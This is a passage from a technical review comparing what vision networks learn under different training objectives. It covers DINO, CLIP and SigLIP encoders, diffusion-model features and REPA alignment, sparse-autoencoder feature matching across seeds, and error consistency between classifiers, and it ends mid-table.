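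The scores in the table above help separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Web-DINO and CLIP models with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same images, had the same score on MMVP. The gap of almost 9 points appeared only in the largest models, because Web-DINO improved with size and CLIP hardly did. Captions may therefore limit how much visual detail a larger model learns, and may matter less in a small model that misses the detail anyway.

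An image-only model can also lose some spatial information when it is trained on more images. As training of the largest Web-DINO went from 2 to 8 billion images, the accuracy of a linear probe for labelling the regions of a scene fell from 49.1 to 42.1 and the error in estimating depth rose from 0.38 to 0.49, while the model's reading improved by 8 points. The objective stayed the same, so captions are not necessarily the reason a model reads well but locates things less well.

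### Encoders that mix objectives

SigLIP 2 adds caption generation, self-distillation and masked prediction to SigLIP's image-caption loss. In tests by Fan and colleagues at a resolution of 224 pixels, SigLIP 2 scored 42.1 on text and charts, compared with 39.5 for SigLIP, and 41.1 on labelling the regions of a scene, compared with 36.5. Self-distillation and masked prediction, which use only images, could explain the gain in labelling, but other parts of the training recipe also changed.

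The largest Web-DINO nearly matched SigLIP 2's overall score (55.2 against 56.3) after seeing 8 billion images, less than a fifth as many as SigLIP 2, but it had about 17 times as many parameters. SigLIP 2 still led at higher resolution, scoring 62.0 at 384 pixels against Web-DINO's 59.9 at 518. Captions may therefore let a smaller encoder reach a given performance, even if a large one can reach it without them.

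DINOv3, which keeps text-related information up to its last layer, is further evidence that an image-only model can do without captions here.

### Separating language, data and scale

The models of Fan and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how captions, scale and the choice of images affect performance on text and charts. Training with captions instead of images alone added 13.2 points at 1 billion parameters and 3.9 at 7 billion. Increasing Web-DINO from 1 to 7 billion parameters added 8.1 points, and showing the largest model four times as many images added another 8.0. Choosing images full of text added 13.6 points at 2 billion parameters. The effect of language therefore depends on the size of the model and probably on the images.

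Training on the same number of images also leaves computation unequal, because DINOv2 processes ten crops of each image, while CLIP processes one image and a caption. A comparison at equal computation could favour CLIP more than these figures do.

No one has yet compared individual features in matched models. Web-DINO and its CLIP counterparts would suit this comparison because they were trained on the same images and come in the same sizes. Researchers could train sparse autoencoders on both, search each model for features matching those in the other, and compare the results with the match between two CLIP models trained from different initialisations. If the feature that responds to both photographs and drawings of crashes appeared in CLIP at every size and never in Web-DINO, captions would be the likely cause. If it appeared in Web-DINO as the number of training images grew, that would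 show that varied images can supply the connection that captions make directly.

A further experiment could train CLIP on the same images with captions that also describe viewpoint, layout and the number of objects. If CLIP then separated the pairs it now confuses, the confusion would be due to what captions usually omit, not to matching images with text itself.

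## What image generators represent compared with recognition models

Researchers trained most of the vision networks compared so far to supply features for other tasks. Image generators are trained only to produce pictures, but they develop features useful for recognition as a by-product. A linear probe usually predicts an image's class less accurately from these features than from those of a good recognition model.

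### Where to read a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no designated encoder output. To obtain a representation, researchers add a chosen level of noise to an image, run the network once with the matching time step, and record the activations at a chosen layer.

In *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) searched for the combination of layer and noise level that gave the best features. Most of their models were U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again, with connections that carry detail directly from the first half to the second. On small images, the best features came from the middle of the enlarging half, with only a little noise in the input. A linear probe on these features reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The best combination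 varied between models and datasets, so taking features from the same layer and noise level in every generator could underestimate some of them.

Denoising also requires detail that a classifier can discard when its classes do not differ in it. Suppose an image consists of a layout with variance 100 and a texture with variance 1, both Gaussian. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of a component with variance $v$ has a squared error of

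$$\frac{v\sigma^2}{v+\sigma^2}.$$

With a noise variance of 0.01, a network that uses the texture can reduce its texture error from 1 to 0.01. With a noise variance of 100, it can reduce that error only to 0.99, though it can still reduce the layout error from 100 to 50. Representing texture therefore helps a lot at low noise but hardly at all at high noise. Predicting the noise instead of the clean image changes only the weight of each noise level in the loss.

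### Linear probes on generators

In the pixel-by-pixel generator iGPT, class information peaks in the middle layers. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020), which introduced iGPT, suggests that the first half of the network gathers context into a global representation, which the second half uses to predict the next pixel.

On ImageNet, a linear probe on the largest iGPT, with 6.8 billion parameters, reached 72.0% accuracy, while SimCLR reached 76.5% with 375 million. Part of this gap may come from resolution, because iGPT received images only 64 pixels wide. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, a smaller iGPT scored 96.3% and SimCLR 95.3%.

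Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a diffusion transformer (DiT) help recognition in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*. They used a latent diffusion model, in which a separate autoencoder first compresses the image and noise is added to the compressed version. They changed the model one step at a time, keeping each change, and probed the middle of the network.

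The table shows linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the features of an ImageNet classifier. A lower FID is better.

| Model | Probe accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original DiT, given class labels | 57.5 | 11.6 |
| Without class labels | 62.5 | 30.9 |
| Without the autoencoder's perceptual loss | 58.4 | 54.3 |
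| Without the autoencoder's adversarial loss | 59.0 | 75.6 |
| With less noise in training | 63.4 | 93.2 |

Removing the class labels made the images worse but the features better, perhaps because a model that receives the class needs to infer less about it from the image. The third row matters for any claim about what generators learn by themselves, because the perceptual loss compares images using the features of a network trained on ImageNet labels. The original autoencoder had therefore already brought some recognition features into the generator. Without this loss, probe accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Further changes improved the features, but they were still worse than those of contrastive and masked methods.

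The model in the last row has the best features but the worst images, so image quality is a poor predictor of feature quality across different training recipes. Within a single recipe, the two can still improve together. For example, iGPT's probe accuracy rose as its prediction loss fell during training.

### Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 match different points

Recognition models do better than image generators when a linear probe predicts an image's class, but the gap is smaller on tasks that depend on location. *A Tale of Two Features* (2023) compares Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with DINOv2 on matching points between two objects of the same kind. For Stable Diffusion, it combines features from three layers in the upsampling half of the U-Net, taken at a low noise level. The paper matches each point to the one with the nearest features in the other image, and counts the match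 as correct if it lies within a tenth of the length of the object's longer side from the true point.

On this test, Stable Diffusion matched 57.2% of points correctly and DINOv2 55.6%. Combining their features raised the score to 64.0%. Stable Diffusion did much better on televisions (53.3% against 24.2%) and potted plants (54.8% against 30.7%), where position within the object matters more than distinctive parts. DINOv2 did better on people (68.2% against 55.0%) and dogs (64.6% against 53.7%).

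When points in one image are matched to points in another, neighbouring points should usually have neighbouring matches. The average jump between neighbouring matches was 5.90 for Stable Diffusion and 10.15 for DINOv2, compared with 3.40 for the correct matches. DINOv2's matches were often precise but included isolated errors, while Stable Diffusion's varied smoothly but sometimes landed on the wrong part of the object.

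On about 31% of points, only one of the two models, DINOv2 or Stable Diffusion, was right. This shows that their features differ in useful ways, although the figure would be about 49% if their successes were independent. The denoising objective is only one possible cause of the difference. *A Tale of Two Features* also mentions DINOv2's augmentations, which may train it to ignore position, and the convolutions in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which may preserve position. The models also had different training images, and only Stable Diffusion trained on captions.

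### Aligning a generator with DINOv2

*Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) directly measured the similarity between generators and recognition models, then changed that similarity. Its main generator was SiT, a diffusion transformer that receives a mixture $(1-t)x + t\epsilon$ of a compressed image $x$ and noise $\epsilon$, and predicts $\epsilon - x$. The paper compared SiT's layers with DINOv2 on 10,000 ImageNet images using CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to shared near neighbours, with $k=10$.

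Even after 7 million training steps, SiT was less similar to DINOv2 than MoCo v3 was. Its similarity increased slowly with model size and training. But it was already more similar to DINOv2 than MAE was, so similarity to DINOv2 does not cleanly separate generators from recognition models. Linear-probe accuracy in SiT peaked at layer 20 of 28 and then fell quickly, much as it did in iGPT.

Their method, REPA, adds a second loss to the denoising loss. A frozen DINOv2 receives the clean image and produces a vector $y_n$ for each of $N$ patches. The generator receives the noisy version, and a small projection network $g$ maps its state $h_n$ at an early layer to a prediction of $y_n$. The combined loss is

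$$L = L_{\text{denoise}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(y_n, g(h_n)\big)\right].$$

The second term rewards early layers for recovering DINOv2's representation of a clean image from its noisy version. Yu and colleagues discard $g$ after training.

Without REPA, the largest SiT reached an FID of 8.3 after 7 million steps. With REPA, it reached 7.9 after 400,000 steps, about 17.5 times faster, and 5.9 after 4 million. The speed-up is measured only in the generator's training steps and excludes the training of DINOv2, which used far more images than SiT's.

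Access to more images is probably not the main reason for the gain. The next table shows how different target encoders affect a smaller SiT after 400,000 steps. The probe column gives ImageNet accuracy at the generator's aligned layer.

| Target encoder | FID | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | not reported |
| MAE | 12.5 | 57.3 |
| DINO | 11.9 | 59.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 11.9 | 63.0 |
| CLIP | 11.0 | 67.2 |
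| SigLIP | 10.2 | 68.8 |
| DINOv2, base size | 9.7 | 65.7 |

DINO trained on ImageNet, as SiT did, and using it as the target still gave about three-quarters of the improvement that DINOv2 gave.

The loss also worked best when applied to an early layer. With a larger DINOv2 as the target, moving the loss from layer 8 to layer 16 of 24 raised the aligned layer's probe accuracy from 68.1% to 71.1% but worsened FID from 10.0 to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that early alignment leaves the remaining layers free to model fine detail.

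### Global meaning or spatial structure

Yu and colleagues concluded that targets with better linear-probe accuracy make better generators. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, tested this with 27 encoders and found only a weak correlation between an encoder's ImageNet accuracy and the generator's FID ($|r| = 0.26$). They then measured how the cosine similarity between two patches of an image depends on the distance between them. One version of the score is

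$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{near}}\big[\cos(y_m,y_n)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{far}}\big[\cos(y_m,y_n)\big],$$

which is high when nearby patches have similar vectors and distant patches do not. Four scores of this kind had correlations with FID of about 0.85 to 0.89 in absolute value.

Some encoders with lower accuracy were better targets for image generators. The large Perception Encoder has an accuracy of 82.8% and gave an FID of 32.3, while a small model derived from it and tuned for spatial tasks has an accuracy of 53.1% and gave an FID of 21.0 (lower is better). SAM2, an encoder for outlining objects, also beat the large Perception Encoder as a target, despite an accuracy of only about 24%.

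These encoders differ in many ways, so Singh and colleagues also changed one encoder directly. They added a multiple of DINOv2's class token to each of its patch vectors. As the multiple rose from 0 to 0.5, ImageNet accuracy on the patches rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Adding the same vector to every patch makes the patches more alike. The experiment therefore shows that more class information cannot make up for this loss of contrast, not that class information is harmful in itself.

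A practical test supported the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues subtracted part of each image's average patch vector from the target and replaced REPA's projection network with a small convolution. Both changes preserve differences between patches, and together they made training converge faster across a range of encoders, model sizes and training methods.

This conflicts more with Yu and colleagues' explanation than with their data. They used fewer encoders, most of them general-purpose, so accuracy and spatial structure may have improved together. The larger set includes encoders that are strong in only one of the two.

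### Turning a generator into a classifier

A text-to-image generator can also classify images without a probe. For an image $x$ and possible classes $y$, Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities selects the class that makes the image most likely. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, approximate this for diffusion models by

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\lVert x - \hat{x}_\theta(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\big].$$

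To classify an image with a diffusion model, researchers add noise to the image and have the model reconstruct it with the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", then repeat this with the name of every other class in place of "dog". They average each prompt's reconstruction error over noise levels with weights $w_t$, and the prompt with the lowest average gives the predicted class. Parti generates an image token by token, so researchers can compute the likelihood of the image under each prompt directly.

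The researchers tested three generators on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images for which they also had human answers. One set combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. The last column measures how much a model's errors fall on the same images as people's errors, beyond the overlap expected from accuracy alone.

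| Model | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy | Agreement with human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (diffusion) | 99 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT with 22 billion parameters | 87 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

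People have an average shape bias of 96%, and agreement between people is about 0.39, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). All three generators had a human-like shape bias, but only Imagen's errors were clearly closer to people's errors than the best recognition models' errors were.

The last row is a control for the effect of noise. Adding diffusion-style noise to an ordinary classifier's images raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%, presumably because noise hides fine texture more than shape. Much of the generators' shape bias may therefore come from noise rather than from learning to generate images. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since Parti trains without it. Imagen also received images only 64 pixels wide, which contain little texture.

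Language could also contribute, because the method compares prompts to make every decision and so depends on the text encoder as well as the image features. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, and CLIP's shape bias fell by 23 points when Jaini and colleagues gave it 80 prompts instead of one. They acknowledge that differences in text encoders, data and model size may affect the comparison. The method also tests the whole generator, so a high shape bias does not imply that a probe on its middle layers would rely on shape.

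### Convergence or borrowed features

This evidence may mean that generators learn the same representation as recognition models, but more slowly. SiT's growing similarity to DINOv2 supports this, though the similarity was still low after 7 million steps. The high similarity of models trained with REPA is not further support, because the added loss directly rewards that similarity.

The other reading, that generators need features from recognition models, is too strong, because SiT reached nearly the same FID without REPA. However, ImageNet labels probably influenced SiT's autoencoder through a perceptual loss. Targets also don't have to come from recognition training to be useful. Singh and colleagues obtained some improvement even with SIFT and HOG, which are hand-designed descriptions of local edges and gradients. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, MAE, which trains by reconstructing pixels,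 gave more than two-thirds of DINOv2's improvement.

Later generators use recognition features more directly. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes a diffusion model that generates the features of a frozen recognition encoder, which a trained decoder then turns into pixels. The model reached an FID of 1.51 on ImageNet without guidance (a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the class label). The best SiT with REPA reached 5.9 without guidance, but the two generators also differ in architecture. For the decoder to work this well, the recognition features must retain much of the detail needed to rebuild an image, even though a classifier could do without it.

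*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that REPA and representation autoencoders are complementary, even when both use the same encoder, and that REPA improves the spatial structure of the generator's intermediate features. The input to such a generator is already a noisy version of REPA's target features, so REPA should be redundant if it helped only by supplying missing information. Part of what a generator gains from a recognition model therefore seems to be a better arrangement of information it already has. All these experiments used still images, and a video generator, which also has to keep objects consistent as they move, might develop more of that arrangement by itself.

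## Which individual features are shared across objectives

Most of the comparisons so far reduce two representations to one number, such as a CKA score, which doesn't identify the features the representations share. For example, suppose class, pose and colour are independent and have equal variance. A network that stores class and pose has a CKA of 0.5 with a network that stores class and colour, where the shared feature is class, and also 0.5 with one that stores pose and colour, where the shared feature is pose.

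To find out which features two networks share, researchers match parts of one network with parts of the other. The parts can be single units or the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns.

### Matching single units

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for units that respond to the same things in eight vision models. Five were recognition models: a supervised ResNet-50, two DINO networks, MAE and CLIP. The other three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs.

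A GAN takes random numbers rather than photographs as input, so the researchers had each GAN generate 1,600 images while recording its activations, then passed the images to the recognition models. They resized the activation maps to a common grid and computed the correlation between every unit of the GAN and every unit of a recognition model, over all images and positions. Two units matched if each was among the other's five most correlated units. A GAN unit counted as common to all the models if it had a match in every recognition model. The researchers grouped duplicates among these common units into concepts.

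The method typically found about 50 shared concepts per dataset, few compared with the thousands of units in each network. For images of the tench, a fish often photographed with the angler who caught it, the concepts shared by one GAN and all five recognition models included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, contours and skin tone. Some matches may be spurious because the method relies on correlation. For example, units matched on a dog's tongue also responded where the tongue would be when it was not visible.

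The method failed on diffusion models in 2023, but *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) made it work on ones that generate an image in a single step. The paper matched units in these models with units in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, a masked autoencoder. The models ranged from 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Two units matched only if each was the other's most correlated unit, which is a stricter rule than the earlier one.

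The number of matches grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%. Untrained networks produced few matches and did not show this trend, so the matching procedure alone does not explain the growth.

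Dravid and colleagues also tested how easy the neurons were to interpret by showing GPT-5.4 the images that most activated each OpenCLIP neuron and asking whether those images had a single visual feature in common. In larger models, the answer was yes for a larger fraction of the shared neurons and a smaller fraction of the rest. They suggest that a network has separate neurons for its most useful features and mixes the others together, in ways that differ from network to network.

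Two networks can share features even when their units do not match. Suppose both represent stripes and fur as independent features with equal variance. One network has a unit for each feature, while the other has a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference. Every unit then has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with both units of the other network, so no unit has a clear match, even though a rotation turns one representation into the other.

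### One dictionary for three models

A sparse autoencoder can find features along any direction, not only along single units. Researchers can train one autoencoder per model and match the features afterwards, as Stevens and colleagues did for CLIP's car-crash feature. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single autoencoder jointly on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT supervised on ImageNet.

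Each model $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and decoder $D^{(i)}$, but all three use the same list of 6,144 concepts. The encoder turns the model's activations $A^{(i)}$ for a set of image patches into a code with one entry per concept, and keeps only the $K$ largest entries for each patch. Each training step picks a model $i$ at random, computes the code from its activations, and has every decoder reconstruct its own model's activations from that code. The loss is

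$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F.$$

The step then updates model $i$'s encoder and decoder. To lower this loss, a concept computed from SigLIP's activations has to help reconstruct DINOv2's and the ViT's as well, so training encourages each entry of the code to mean the same thing in all three models. Reconstructing one model's activations from another's worked better than predicting the average activation, so the models share some features.

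Thasarathan and colleagues scored how universal each concept is in two ways. A concept "fires" on a patch when its entry in the code exceeds a threshold. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of all the concept's firings, the firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i.$$

Each concept's score is 1 if it fires equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts scored at the top of the range, and few scored below 0.2.

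Entropy depends only on the number of firings, so a concept can score 1 even if it responds to different patches in each model. The second score, the co-fire proportion, corrects for this by measuring the share of a concept's firings in one model that coincide with firings in both of the others. It was above 0.5 only for about the 100 concepts that contributed most to the reconstruction. The table gives the average for each model, along with the share of the concepts that also appeared when the researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder on that model alone. They counted two concepts as the same if the cosine between their directions was above 0.5.

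| Model | Average co-fire proportion | Also found by a separate autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.27 | 26 |
| SigLIP | 0.34 | 23 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.33 | 38 |

DINOv2's low co-fire proportion can't establish that SigLIP and the ViT have more concepts in common, although Thasarathan and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. The score counts only patches where all three models fire. For any one concept, that count is the same in every model, so a lower proportion means only that the concept fires more often in that model.

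Concepts that co-fired more often also contributed more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 overall and 0.89 among concepts that co-fired at least 1,000 times. Part of this correlation is expected, because a concept that fires often has more chances to co-fire and also has a higher average activation, which is part of the researchers' measure of contribution.

Some concepts fired only in DINOv2. They responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, objects at different depths, and the top faces and corners of box-like objects. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's mix of view matching and masked prediction. This is plausible, but the three models were also trained on different images. A concept may also be present in SigLIP or the ViT without firing if it is never among the $K$ strongest for a patch.

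### Single dimensions in DINOv2 and a supervised ViT

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, compare DINOv2 with a supervised ViT without training an autoencoder. Both models are ViT-Base networks with 768 dimensions. The researchers took the final class token for 1,000 ImageNet images and kept only the sign of each dimension. They then tested how well each sign separates a broad class, such as birds, from all other images. If a dimension is positive for a share $p^+$ of the birds and a share $p^-$ of the other images, its score is

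$$\frac{1 + |p^+ - p^-|}{2}.$$

This equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for a detector that uses only the sign. A dimension that is positive for 80% of the birds and 30% of the other images scores 0.75, while an uninformative one scores about 0.5. For six of the 12 classes, the table shows how many dimensions scored above 0.70.

| Class | Images | DINOv2 | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
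| Dog | 118 | 0 | 8 |
| Bird | 38 | 1 | 8 |
| Insect | 20 | 6 | 36 |
| Primate | 18 | 30 | 107 |
| Cat | 13 | 26 | 48 |
| Flower | 11 | 9 | 29 |

Nalagatla and colleagues report a median of 5 such dimensions per class for DINOv2 and 12 for the ViT, although the medians calculated from their counts for individual classes are 3.5 and 13. At least one dimension passed for 9 of the 12 classes in DINOv2 and for 11 in the ViT. They conclude that training on labels sharpens an organisation that is already present without labels.

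The counts for the smallest classes are less informative than they look. With only 11 flower images, about 9 of the 768 dimensions would pass the test for flowers by chance if each dimension were positive for a random half of the images. DINOv2 has the same number. Almost none would pass by chance for dogs, birds, insects or primates, and the ViT has more passing dimensions than DINOv2 for all four.

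Nalagatla and colleagues describe the training objective as the only difference between the models, but they list different training data, with 142 million images for DINOv2 and ImageNet for the ViT. The test also favours the ViT because it uses ImageNet classes. The models may differ in how they spread information over their dimensions rather than in what they represent. Matching each image to its nearest neighbour using only the signs of the values was 93% accurate in DINOv2 and 96% accurate in the ViT, a much smaller gap than when single dimensions were compared.

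### When a different seed gives different features

The main objection to using autoencoders for such comparisons is that their features depend on the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. Both had about 32,000 features and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order.

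The researchers paired the features one to one to maximise total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. Among autoencoders trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features.

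Features without a partner were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activations well, but the closest feature in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So a clear meaning is not evidence that a feature is unique to a model. If a search for DINOv2's features in SigLIP failed to find 58% of them, that would be no worse than the result for two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia.

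The same problem affects the last column of the table for the universal autoencoder. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that only joint training uncovers the concepts missing from the separate autoencoders. But Paulo and Belrose, using a stricter threshold, found similar or only slightly higher overlap between autoencoders trained from different seeds, so many of those concepts might also be missing from a second separate autoencoder. Their experiments used language models, and the rate for vision models could differ. They also found that autoencoders that keep only the $K$ largest entries, as the universal one does, depend more on the seed than those with an ordinary sparsity penalty.

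### Which features are stable

Later work suggests that the unstable features matter less than the stable ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Removing a single unstable feature had little effect, and most unstable features responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

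However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds, so they are not just noise. Each autoencoder divides a subspace into directions differently. For example, two sets of four perpendicular directions can span the same four-dimensional space while every direction in one set has an absolute cosine of 0.5 with every direction in the other. At a threshold of 0.7, no feature would have a partner.

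The universal autoencoder's most widely shared concepts are its most reliable result. The 1,000 concepts that co-fired most were also more likely than the rest to appear in the separate autoencoders. The concepts that fire only in DINOv2 need more evidence, and so do their labels. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) studied autoencoders trained on the same three kinds of model. It found that common measures of feature interpretability did not correlate with one another, or with a test in which a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict the feature's activations. A label such as "perspective" should at least pass a test of this kind on new images.

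### Separating the objective from the seed

To show that a feature is unique to an objective, researchers would need a second network trained on the same images with the same objective, as for CLIP's crash feature. They would also need several autoencoders per network. *PhysSAE* (2026) uses part of this design for networks that solve physics equations, with three autoencoders for each separately trained network. Matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of the concentration of causal effects was stable across networks.

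This design can measure how often a feature reappears in a second autoencoder on the same network, in a second network with the same objective, and in a network with a different objective. If the rates were 45%, 40% and 25%, only the drop from 40% to 25% could be due to the objective. The autoencoders also need independent starting weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that one type of autoencoder had seemed more stable across seeds only because the runs shared an initialisation.

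Researchers have to match features from different models by their activations on the same images, because the models' dimensions do not correspond. Even then, a low match may not mean that a feature is absent. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, follow features through the training of a single ViT and point out that a feature may seem to disappear when it has only rotated or split into several.

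A linear probe can help show whether SigLIP lacks the information in DINOv2's vanishing-point concept or just has no separate concept for it. If a probe on SigLIP's patch representations could predict where the concept fires in new images, SigLIP would contain the information. If the probe failed on SigLIP but succeeded on a second DINOv2 trained from a different initialisation, the information would be missing from SigLIP, at least in linear form.

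## Whether models trained differently make the same mistakes

Matching features requires access to a network's activations, but researchers can also compare two networks using only their answers, by checking whether they misclassify the same images. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy might fail on the same fifth of the images or on mostly different ones.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this overlap with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences for agreement between raters, and call it *error consistency*. For two classifiers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be $c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Kappa is then

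$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images. If they actually do so on 84%, kappa is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$. Both models are then wrong on 12 out of 100 images, compared with 4 if their errors were independent. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that for equally accurate classifiers, kappa can be interpreted as the probability that one classifier copies the other's result on an image, if it otherwise succeeds or fails independently.

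### Supervised and contrastive networks

*Beyond accuracy* compares 16 supervised convolutional networks on pictures unlike their training photographs: 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For the combined images, the correct answer is the object that supplies the shape. The networks' errors overlapped with one another more than people's did. The highest kappa, 0.79, was between an 18-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet.

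*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compares 24 supervised networks with eight contrastive ones, including three sizes of SimCLR and two versions of MoCo, on the same three sets of images. On each set, kappa between a contrastive and a supervised network was as high as kappa between two networks of the same kind. Kappa averaged 0.32 between people, but was much lower between people and either kind of network.

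The researchers take this as a sign that the two objectives lead to similar strategies. However, kappa doesn't measure which wrong answer a network gives. In another of their tests, which used strong noise, a supervised ResNet-50 answered "knife" to almost everything, while three contrastive networks answered "clock". Under kappa, these answers would count as agreement on every picture that showed neither object.

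### What the networks have in common

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) suspect that the overlap comes from the training images. Networks trained on the same photographs may learn the same shortcuts, which are cues that happen to predict the class. As evidence, they report that kappa was much lower between two copies of one architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of ImageNet with painted textures, than between two different architectures trained on the same images. Shared architecture probably does not explain the overlap, since the supervised networks came from many different families.

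Augmentation explains one difference between the networks. SimCLR was more accurate than the other contrastive networks on images that were noisy, low in contrast or stripped of coarse detail. Supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentations did equally well in the 2021 study, so the contrastive loss was not the cause. This test measured accuracy rather than error overlap, so it is still unclear whether shared augmentations lead networks to make the same mistakes.

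The networks also shared the ImageNet labels, because each contrastive encoder needed a classifier trained on them before it could assign images to categories. Two encoders with quite different representations could therefore make similar errors if their classifiers relied on the same few features.

### Larger models and CLIP

The 2021 study compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images. On sketches, most models made similar errors, whether they were supervised, contrastive or vision transformers. A few models trained on much more data made errors closer to people's, especially CLIP and SWSL (a classifier trained on 940 million images).

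Geirhos and colleagues could not trace CLIP's result to a single cause. The amount of data alone does not explain it, because a classifier called Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images and still had low error consistency with people. CLIP's loss alone does not explain it either, because a ResNet-50 trained with that loss did poorly on the unusual images. A model called SWSL came close to CLIP's agreement with people on five of the image sets, although it had a standard convolutional architecture and a different loss.

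### More different training, more different errors

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 models and reached a different conclusion. They compared each model with a supervised ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet test images, and limited their main analysis to models with 74 to 78% accuracy. The more the training methods differed, the more often exactly one of the two networks was right.

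The table shows some of their results. The kappa values are calculated from the other figures and a ResNet-50 accuracy of 76.2%. The last column gives the accuracy of the two networks' combined predictions. ALIGN, like CLIP, learns to match images with captions. "From names" means the model classified images by comparing them with the class names, without training a classifier on ImageNet.

| Second network | Accuracy (%) | Only one right (%) | Kappa | Combined accuracy (%) |
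|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new initialisation | 76.2 | 8.5 | 0.77 | 77.3 |
| MobileNet-V2, supervised | 77.3 | 10.3 | 0.71 | 78.5 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.60 | 78.9 |
| SimCLR, fine-tuned | 75.6 | 12.8 | 0.65 | 78.4 |
| CLIP-S, trained classifier | 75.7 | 16.9 | 0.54 | 80.4 |
| CLIP-L, from names | 76.6 | 21.4 | 0.41 | 83.2 |
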